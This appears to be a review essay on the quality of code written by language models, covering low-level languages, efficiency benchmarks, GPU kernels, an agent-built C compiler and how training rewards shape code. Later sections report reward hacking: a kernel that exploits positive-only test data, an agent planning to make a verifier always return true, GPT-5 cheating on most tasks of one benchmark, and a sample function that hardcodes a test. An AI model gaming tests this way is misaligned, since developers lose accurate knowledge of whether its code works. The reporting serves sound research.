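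If the developer never mentions that there will be a million customer records, an agent's draft of the specification is unlikely to include that detail. The developer can still add it during the review, but only by reading the draft closely enough to notice the omission. One interviewee in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* predicted that "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created".

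## High-level and low-level languages

A specification leaves many decisions to the model, and the programming language can add many more. Python is a high-level language, so it hides most details of the machine. When a Python program builds a list, Python finds the memory, arranges the data and later frees the space. C and C++ leave most of these choices to the programmer, and in assembly the programmer chooses the processor's individual instructions. A program's speed and portability therefore depend more on the model's code when the language is lower-level.

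### What a low-level language leaves to the programmer

Suppose each customer record takes 200 bytes, eight of which hold the balance. Processors fetch memory in blocks, usually of 64 bytes. A C program that adds up a million balances stored inside the records fetches about a million blocks. If the programmer keeps the balances together in a separate array, eight fit in each block, so the program needs to fetch only 125,000. The programmer also has to track the size of that array, because code that writes past its end can corrupt other data or crash the program.

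A compiler translates C into processor instructions and takes care of many other details, but the code often lacks information that the compiler needs. This function adds a fee to every price:

```c
void add_fee(double *total, const double *price,
             const double *fee, int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        total[i] = price[i] + *fee;
}
```

Modern processors can add several numbers with one instruction. The compiler cannot simply use such instructions here, because a caller might pass a `fee` stored in the `total` array, and the loop would then change the fee partway through. The compiler has to insert a check for overlap or handle the numbers one at a time. A programmer who knows that the data never overlap can mark the pointers with the keyword `restrict`, which makes the check unnecessary.

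Tuning of this kind often makes code less portable. A developer can compile ordinary C for many kinds of processor, but code that uses AVX2 instructions, which handle 256 bits at a time, runs only on Intel, AMD and compatible processors. Assembly code needs a separate version for each processor family.

### The same problems in six languages

*EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on the same 623 contest problems in each of six languages. A program that fails any test scores zero. Otherwise its score is the running time of the fastest expert solution divided by its own, with a maximum of 1. The last two columns show the average score of each model's correct programs, which is its overall average divided by the share of problems it solved.

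| Language | Solved by DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1's score | Correct programs, DeepSeek-R1 | Correct programs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 69.0% | 64.0% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Python | 74.6% | 67.3% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| JavaScript | 71.4% | 63.3% | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Go | 73.4% | 60.2% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| C++ | 75.1% | 60.9% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Java | 73.2% | 52.2% | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The benchmark's main result is that the best model, Qwen3-32B, reached 62% of human efficiency, but this score counts wrong programs as zero. Qwen3-32B solved 70.4% of the problems, so its correct programs averaged 88% of human efficiency. Wrong answers account for more than three-quarters of its shortfall.

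Both models in the table scored lower on efficiency in Java, C++ and Go than in the other three languages. The gap was much larger for GPT-4o, whose correct programs averaged 0.78 in Python and 0.33 in C++, than for Qwen3-32B, whose correct programs averaged 0.92 and 0.85. These scores compare programs only with expert code in the same language. C++ usually runs many times faster than Python, so a C++ program with a score of 0.8 would normally still run faster than a Python program with a score of 0.9.

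The comparison with expert solutions may also make the models' Python look better than it is. When Qing and colleagues could not find a human solution in a language, they had o3-mini translate one from another language without changing the method. A Python solution translated line by line from C++ may be slower than one a Python expert would write.

Most efficiency research cannot show such differences because it covers only one language. Of the nine earlier benchmarks that Qing and colleagues compare, seven use only Python, one uses only C++, and one has 30 tasks across four languages.

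### Complexity and correctness by language

Models' C++ may lag on speed, but it is usually simpler than human C++. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had eleven models solve each of 200 problems from the contest site Codeforces 32 times. Every model except Gemma 3 27B wrote C and C++ with lower cyclomatic complexity than the human solutions, but all eleven wrote more complex Python than people did. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because models are more used to solving algorithmic problems in C and C++. Human contest code may also be an easy standard to beat, as in the SonarQube study.

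Human code scored lowest on the study's maintainability index in C and C++ and second-lowest in Python. The standard formula depends much more on length than on complexity. Doubling the lines of code lowers the score by 11 points, while raising complexity from 5 to 10 lowers it by only about one. One version of the index gives up to 50 extra points for comments. A model that writes compact, well-commented code can therefore score well even if its logic is more tangled.

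For larger changes, the website of Kotlin, a language common in Android apps, publishes a leaderboard of coding agents. The November 20, 2026 update (Kotlin, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code first, with 75.3% of tasks resolved, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex third, with 70.7%. The last of the 13 setups, GPT-6 Luna in Codex, resolved 54.3%. Gemini 4 Argon resolved 55.0%, but it averaged 27 minutes a task with a limit of 30, so it probably ran out of time on many. The scores show that the best agents can handle most realistic work in a language with much less public code than Python. They don't show whether agents are worse at Kotlin, because the tasks differ from those in Python benchmarks.

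### Low-level edits in real projects

Python libraries often run their most demanding computations in C, C++ or Cython, a mixture of Python and C. Of the 102 speed-up tasks in GSO, 60 required edits outside Python. Shetty and colleagues found that o4-mini, given ten attempts per task, succeeded on 21.4% of the 42 tasks that needed only Python edits and 4.0% of the other 60.

Sometimes the agent avoided low-level code. When the developer's fix had changed C or C++ files, o4-mini did not edit any such files 40% of the time. In one task, it had to speed up a NumPy operation written in C, but after looking through the C files it wrote a Python function to replace the operation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, made unnecessary changes to C code in 9.2% of cases where the developer had changed only Python.

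Models sometimes failed even when they edited the right file. In an example on the GSO website, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote part of the image library Pillow with AVX2 instructions that process eight pixels at a time. Near the edge of an image, the code accessed memory outside the image and crashed the program. In Python, indexing past the end of a list raises an error that identifies the exact line. The same model did better on another task, where the developer had made an array grow in more efficient steps. Claude calculated the final size in advance, so the array never had to grow.

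Newer models can do some of this work. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 45 GSO tasks (44.1%). Only 42 tasks need Python alone, so it must have solved at least three of the others.

Work on compilers is harder still. LLVM is a large C++ project that supplies the core of many compilers. On real LLVM issues, the agents in *LLVM-Bench* (2026) resolved an average of 6.21%, and produced code that compiled for only 22.36%. The runs cost about 19 cents per issue. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) asked agents to add 19 small optimisations that LLVM lacked and compared the results with the developers' own. No agent matched the developers on both correctness and usefulness. A typical fault was an optimisation that covered too few cases.

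### Faster code than the compiler's

A model can sometimes supply a fact that the compiler needs, such as the promise in `add_fee` that the data never overlap. *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 120 C and C++ programs. Each contains a speedup that the compiler misses, with evidence for it in the surrounding code, tests or documentation. The model has to find the fact, cite the evidence and change the code without compiling or timing anything. It succeeds if the change is correct and the program runs at least 5% faster than the fastest of three optimised builds of the original.

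| Model | Correct changes | At least 5% faster | Programs sped up in one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.8% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.3% | 63.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 41.7% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 7.7% | 5.0% | 20.8% |

Jiang and colleagues wrote 100 of the programs for the experiment and took 20 from scientific software. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on the first group and 67.0% on the second. Depending on the model, a typical correct change made the programs written for the experiment 1.95 to 7.29 times as fast, but the scientific ones only 1.04 to 1.29 times as fast. Every program was known to contain a missed speedup, so the results do not show how often models would find one in ordinary code. All timings come from one Apple computer.

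A program may also run faster for reasons other than the intended change. *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (2026) checks the code's structure as well as its running time, and reports that such speedups are common. Changes to data structures and algorithms were among the hardest for models to make.

Assembly gives a model the most freedom. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 models C programs and the assembly that the GCC compiler produced at `-O3`, a high optimisation setting, and asked for something faster. Claude Opus 4 did best, with 51.5% of its programs passing the tests and an average speedup of 1.43. That average counts a failed or slower program as a speedup of 1, because a developer can always keep GCC's version, so the programs that passed averaged about 1.8. The C programs were contest submissions, some of them probably inefficient, which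 left more room for improvement than carefully tuned code would.

Many other models failed almost completely. GPT-4o passed 5.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 never did, although copying GCC's assembly unchanged would have passed every test. Yet in *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct assembly for 45.70% of 151 programs and beat the compiler's `-O3` version in 21.85% of cases. In that experiment, it translated a compiler's internal form of each program instead of editing finished assembly. The difference between these results suggests that the set-up matters as much as general skill with assembly. *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (2025) found invalid instructions, wrong registers and mishandled symbols in generated assembly, and concluded that general-purpose models were not yet practical for this task.

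Wei and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, on 7,872 further programs. The training reward was zero for a program that failed any test and equal to the speedup for a correct one. The model's pass rate rose from 61.4% to 95.0%, and its average speedup rose from 1.10 to 1.46, slightly above that of Claude Opus 4, a far larger model.

### GPU programs

A GPU kernel is a small program that thousands of threads run at once. Machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch already include kernels that NVIDIA's engineers have tuned for years, and these are hard for a model to outperform. Results on KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing problems, had seemed to show that models could do so. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) found that much of the advantage came from how the benchmark measured it.

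The original benchmark timed PyTorch without TF32, a one-line setting that runs matrix multiplications on faster GPU units at slightly lower precision. A generated kernel that used those units looked impressive for matching a speed that PyTorch users can already get. The benchmark also tested kernels only on random numbers between 0 and 1. For ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, GPT-5.5's kernel returned the input unchanged when it had the same shape as the test data. That is the right answer for positive numbers, and the benchmark recorded a speedup of 374 times.

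With TF32 switched on and hidden tests that include negative numbers, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. None of the other six models did better. GPT-5.5 still wrote at least one correct kernel for 96% to 99% of the problems, depending on the difficulty level. Its best of five attempts beat PyTorch on 52% of single operations and 64.9% of short chains of operations, but on only 32% of full neural networks. Of its correct kernels, 28% used more memory than PyTorch.

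The models in that test got no feedback on their kernels. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) reports that agents with suitable tools and information can approach expert tuning on varied GPU tasks. *LLM4LLM* (2026) collects results from several specialised systems. One of them, KernelBlaster, averaged a tenfold speedup over PyTorch's ordinary mode, but its geometric mean speedup, which is much less affected by a few huge values, was only 2.6 times. Gains over the ordinary mode may shrink against a faster baseline, as GPT-5.5's did.

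### A C compiler written by agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a C compiler that may be the largest low-level project by agents so far. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks in early 2026, at a cost of just under $20,000. Without internet access, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler can build Linux for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

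Much of Carlini's work went into tests. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only a random few. If Linux then worked, the bug was not in those few files. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files.

Carlini reports that the compiler emits less efficient code with all its optimisations on than GCC does with all its optimisations off, although one agent was assigned to improve this. He calls the compiler's Rust code reasonable but far below what an expert would write. The agents often wrote functions that already existed, so another agent had to merge the duplicates.

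Outside tests mostly confirm that the output is slow, but by very different amounts.

| Test | Compared with GCC |
|---|---|
| Eight standard C benchmarks (Chips and Cheese) | More than 70% lower performance on average |
| Simulator of a simple computer (Gnanasekaran) | 2.76 times slower than GCC's `-O2`, but 12% faster than GCC without optimisation |
| The database SQLite (harshanu.space) | 737 times slower than GCC without optimisation |

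The first result comes from Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, and the second from Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*. The SQLite figure in harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) needs care because a single query took 98% of the time. The database gave correct answers but took two hours and six minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds with GCC. The other 41 operations together took about two minutes, roughly 12 times as long as with GCC. The article attributes the slow query to the compiler keeping variables in memory instead of in registers, the processor's fastest storage. That made a small test program about four times slower, which cannot explain a query that ran 158,000 times slower. The GCC version finished the query in 0.047 seconds, too little time for the billion steps the article describes, so the slow version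 was probably doing work that the fast one skipped, perhaps because of a bug.

By April, a modified copy of the compiler, LCCC (2026), produced code nearly as fast as GCC's at `-O2` on several small programs. Its code matched GCC's on a matrix multiplication and took 20% longer to sort a list. The original design evidently did not rule out fast code, though this does not show that the agents could have reached this speed on their own.

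### Training code, feedback and difficulty

A common explanation for weak low-level code is a shortage of training examples. Wei and colleagues point out that large collections of good assembly are scarce. *KForge* (2026) notes that research on generated GPU kernels concentrates on NVIDIA's chips, for which training material is abundant. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Jones (2026) found that Claude's compiler was poor at rejecting invalid C, and attributed this to the rarity of such mistakes in public C code. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the compiler for Modular and recognised the designs of LLVM and GCC in it, so the training data helped there.

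DeepSeek-R1 solved slightly more EffiBench-X problems in C++ than in Python, but its correct C++ programs were further behind the experts' in efficiency. A shortage of examples does not explain this, since C++ is the usual language of programming contests. The kind of example may matter more than the number, because most training code shows a correct solution rather than the fastest one. Wei and colleagues' small model improved greatly once its training rewarded speed.

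Compilers do give feedback, but mostly about syntax and type errors. Rust's compiler also rejects many unsafe uses of memory, while a C compiler would usually accept the code that crashed Pillow. Neither warns that a correct program is slow. This fits the history of Claude's compiler, which was thoroughly tested for correctness and came out correct but slow. Lattner, quoted in Willison (2026), likewise argues that current AI is good at combining known techniques and meeting measurable goals, but weaker at the open-ended generalisation that production systems demand. Feedback is not always necessary, though, as GPT-5.6 Sol made most of its C and C++ programs faster without running any of them.

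The tasks also differ. A model asked for faster assembly competes with GCC, a model asked for a GPU kernel competes with NVIDIA, and in many of the GSO tasks that need C, a developer had found no adequate fix in Python. Even within C and C++, results range from GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.3%, on short programs known to allow a speedup, to the agents' 6.21% on LLVM issues. Those figures come from different models, but much of the gap probably comes from having to find the right place in a huge project. EffiBench-X uses the same tasks in every language, and some models still wrote much slower code in C++. Its programs are short, though, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty in a project like NumPy comes from the language.

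## Explanations for the uneven quality

LLMs may write slow C++ and assembly because they lack good training examples or feedback about speed, and either cause could produce faults in any language. Quality may also be uneven because some qualities take far more effort to check than others, or because a model often lacks information that the code depends on. All four explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

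| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Models imitate their training code | Faults that are common in the training code are common in the output, and cleaning the data reduces them |
| Training rewards only passing tests | Such training raises pass rates but no other quality, unless developers add that quality to the reward |
| Some qualities are expensive to check | Models improve fastest on whatever a computer can score cheaply |
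| The model lacks information | Supplying the missing fact removes the fault, with no further training |

### Imitation of public code

Each step in the first stage of training adjusts a model's parameters to make whatever the human author wrote next more probable. This favours common code, whether or not it is good. Much public code consists of exercises, short scripts and small projects, whose authors had little reason to measure speed or write logs for an operations team. A model that imitates this code would write short solutions that suit small inputs and log little, much like the customer-records function.

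*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers and counted 101 reported links between a fault in training data and a fault in generated code. Of these, 61 concerned correctness, and only four connected inefficient training code with inefficient output. Just one connected poorly structured training code with poorly structured output, and it came from a study that examined only the output and suggested public code as the cause. The review sorts faults in generated code into eight categories, none of them for observability or portability.

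Retraining models on changed data is a better test of whether training data causes code smells than comparing generated code with human code. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) describes further training on a public Python dataset and on a version of it without code smells. SonarQube found fewer smells in the output of models trained on the cleaned version, while training on the original data made the models' smells worse than before. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) reports a strong correlation between smells in generated and human code and attributes them to training data. This evidence is weaker because a difficult task could produce smells in both. Cleaning the data can also have little effect. In one experiment that He and colleagues cite, removing training files with syntax errors lowered the share of invalid outputs only from 7.13% to 6.68%.

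Imitation explains outdated library calls well. In a study of Rust from the same review, models solved 56.1% of tasks that relied on interfaces they could have seen in training and 32.5% of tasks that relied on newer ones. Imitation explains untidiness less well. Agents on SlopCodeBench wrote code that was more than twice as verbose as the average human repository, whereas models that only imitated would write code about as untidy as human code. Part of that gap may exist because the comparison used well-maintained projects, while training data also includes abandoned ones.

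### Rewards for passing tests

After this first stage, developers often train coding models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several programs for the same task, a computer tests them, and the training makes programs that pass more likely. One common method, GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation), compares each program with the others written for the same task.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only passing tests does not favor fast code over slow code. Suppose a model writes eight versions of `remove_duplicates`. Four are slow because they compare every pair of rows, two are fast because they use a set, and two crash. Passing the tests earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, so the average is 0.75. The simplest form of the method subtracts this average from each reward, so all six working versions, slow and fast, get +0.25 and the two that crash get −0.75. If all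 eight versions pass, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, even if all eight are slow.

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how different rewards affect the code that models learn to write. They trained small Qwen models on Python exercises and measured maintainability with MyPy, a type checker. A program passed only if MyPy found no problems, such as a function that doesn't declare its return type. The table shows the results for their largest model, which has seven billion parameters.

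| Reward | Passed the tests | Passed the type checker | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Type checker only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Rewarding only passed tests improved correctness but barely changed the type-checker result. Adding the type checker to the reward raised that result to 92.3% without reducing correctness. On a separate set of database tasks, the share of programs without a security flaw fell from 88% to 6% under the tests-only reward. However, type declarations are only a small part of maintainability, and the researchers measured the type-checker result with the same tool they had used in the reward.

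Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on speed in *RLPF*, using a 32-billion-parameter model. They reward a correct program mainly for how much of the gap in running time between a simple baseline and an expert's version it closes. If the baseline takes ten seconds, the expert's code two and the model's code four, the model's code closes six of the eight seconds and earns 0.75, plus a small bonus for beating the baseline. A failing program earns slightly more if it compiles or runs.

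After training on tests alone, 36.6% of the model's correct programs were no faster than the baseline. With the speed reward, the figure was 15.0%, and the model also solved slightly more tasks (54.6% vs. 50.0%). However, the benefit carried over only weakly to EffiBench-X, where the model's programs were 3.9% faster than before training.

Both experiments support the reward explanation for small and medium-sized open models. Companies rarely publish the rewards they use to train their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much that training already rewards quality.

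### Training that favours longer answers

Some training may also encourage unnecessary length. Chatbot developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and train the language model to score higher on the reward model. Kadam cites work by Singhal and colleagues, who found that most of the gains in reward came from longer answers and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement.

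GRPO has a separate bias towards length, according to Liu and colleagues. The original formula averages over the tokens in a response, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Over time, wrong answers in particular grow longer.

Neither study measured code quality. A longer response may contain more reasoning or explanation but no more code, and Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether wordy reasoning leads to wordy code. The length biases are consistent with the verbosity of agents' programs, but another comparison in the same review found that models' solutions tended to be shorter than the reference solutions, though more complicated.

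### The cost of checking

Tests are a convenient reward because a computer can run them on a short function in well under a second and get a yes or no. Speed is much harder to score. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tried adding running time to the reward for programming-contest problems. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could change which program looked faster. When unchanged programs were timed on the busy training computers, each program's rank among human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentage points.

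Rewarding speed with these tests barely helped. The researchers then generated about 353,000 tests with larger inputs, ran them on separate machines and redesigned both the reward and the training method. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only on correctness wrote a program that was correct and at least as fast as the median human solution 30.7% of the time. With the new system, the rate rose to 50.4% and correctness held steady. Only 1,302 of the 12,275 original problems were suitable for timing.

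Maintainability takes far more work to judge. Jing and colleagues' training run needed scores for about 56,500 programs (1,413 tasks, eight attempts each, five passes through the data). In one audit that He and colleagues cite, people spent 66 hours checking 58 generated programs. At that pace, 56,500 programs would take about 64,000 hours, or 32 years of full-time work. Reviewers would also only be predicting how hard the code will be to change, because that difficulty appears months later.

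Observability is even harder to score because developers would have to trigger failures on purpose and measure how quickly an engineer or another model finds the cause.

Measuring qualities beyond correctness takes a lot of work, which also limits benchmarks. The first version of FrontierCode took maintainers over 6,000 hours in total, whereas SWE-bench reuses tests that projects already had. Similarly, code reviewers can see test results but have to imagine future changes and production failures. This may partly explain why managers told New Relic that generated code looks better in review but does worse in production.

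The difficulty of testing cannot explain every gap, however. One workflow file can run a project's tests on Linux, macOS and Windows, yet many of the patches in OS-Bench that worked on Linux failed on Windows. These tests can improve generated code only if they are used in training or the agent runs them.

### Training for quality directly

If the reward is the problem, developers could train models for quality. Sivapiran (2026), in a master's thesis at York University, tried this with five open models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The training taught the models to favour the better of two answers. Some pairs targeted correct function, and others targeted qualities such as readability, style and efficiency. For models already trained to follow instructions, the thesis reports average gains of 10.6% in non-functional quality and 4.9% in function.

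A language model rated the non-functional quality of each answer out of ten. With one of the two training methods, only Llama 3 8B clearly improved, from 5.42 to 6.53, while three models hardly changed and CodeLlama dropped from 0.60 to 0.44. The average of the five percentage changes is slightly negative, so the 10.6% probably covers only the cases that improved.

Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with a reward for programs that passed their tests and triggered no warnings from static analysis tools. The training mostly improved the qualities it rewarded. The larger model produced 12.9 maintainability issues per thousand lines, compared with 19.2 for the original model with the same number of calls. But the cognitive complexity of its code (8.39, compared with 8.86) and the code's rating from a language-model judge (4.51, compared with 4.48) barely changed.

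A model can also raise its score without writing better code. In Yao and colleagues' early experiments, rewarding quality alone led to empty programs. In the later experiment on Python exercises, after the smallest model was trained on the quality reward alone, 99.8% of its programs passed the type checker but only 4.4% passed the tests.

Models can cheat on tests as well. Kadam cites a leading developer's training run in which an agent planned to make a verification function always return true. On a benchmark designed to detect code that handles only the tested cases, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks. Combining tests with a quality checker therefore doesn't guarantee good code. Suppose the ten repeated rows come last in the 100-row customer test:

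```python
def remove_duplicates(rows: list[dict[str, str]]) -> list[dict[str, str]]:
    return rows[:90]
```

The function returns the first 90 rows of any list, so it passes that test. It also has the lowest possible complexity and declares its types correctly. It would fail a second test with different data, which is why Kadam recommends judging a trained model by measures that were not used in training.

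### What better models would change

Faults that models copy from public code should become rarer, because later training can replace those habits. Models that solve more problems already tend to trigger far fewer maintainability warnings. But training can't cover library versions released after it ends, so an agent will still have to look up the documentation or run the code.

Making a model more capable does not by itself correct for a training reward that ignores code quality. When Yao and colleagues trained models on tests alone, 15% to 17% of the resulting programs passed the type checker, whether the model had half a billion parameters or seven billion. Kadam's comparison of thirteen models fits this pattern, since the stronger models' code was hardly any faster on short problems. Developers would have to change the reward, just as they can remove GRPO's length bias by changing its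 formula.

Better models should make code quality faster and cheaper to check. Agents can fit months of maintenance into hours by repeatedly extending a program, as on SlopCodeBench, and a capable model could review thousands of programs for much less money than a team of engineers. However, a model judging code may itself prefer longer answers, and Kadam found no study of code that controls for this.

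Missing information, such as the size of next month's import, would be a problem for even the most capable model. The model can generate a clarifying question, or it can generate code that works either way. For removing duplicates, code that works either way takes almost no extra effort, because the version that uses a set is no longer than the slow one. Other choices trade one quality for another, such as tuning code to one processor so that it runs faster only there, and someone has to tell the model which quality matters more.
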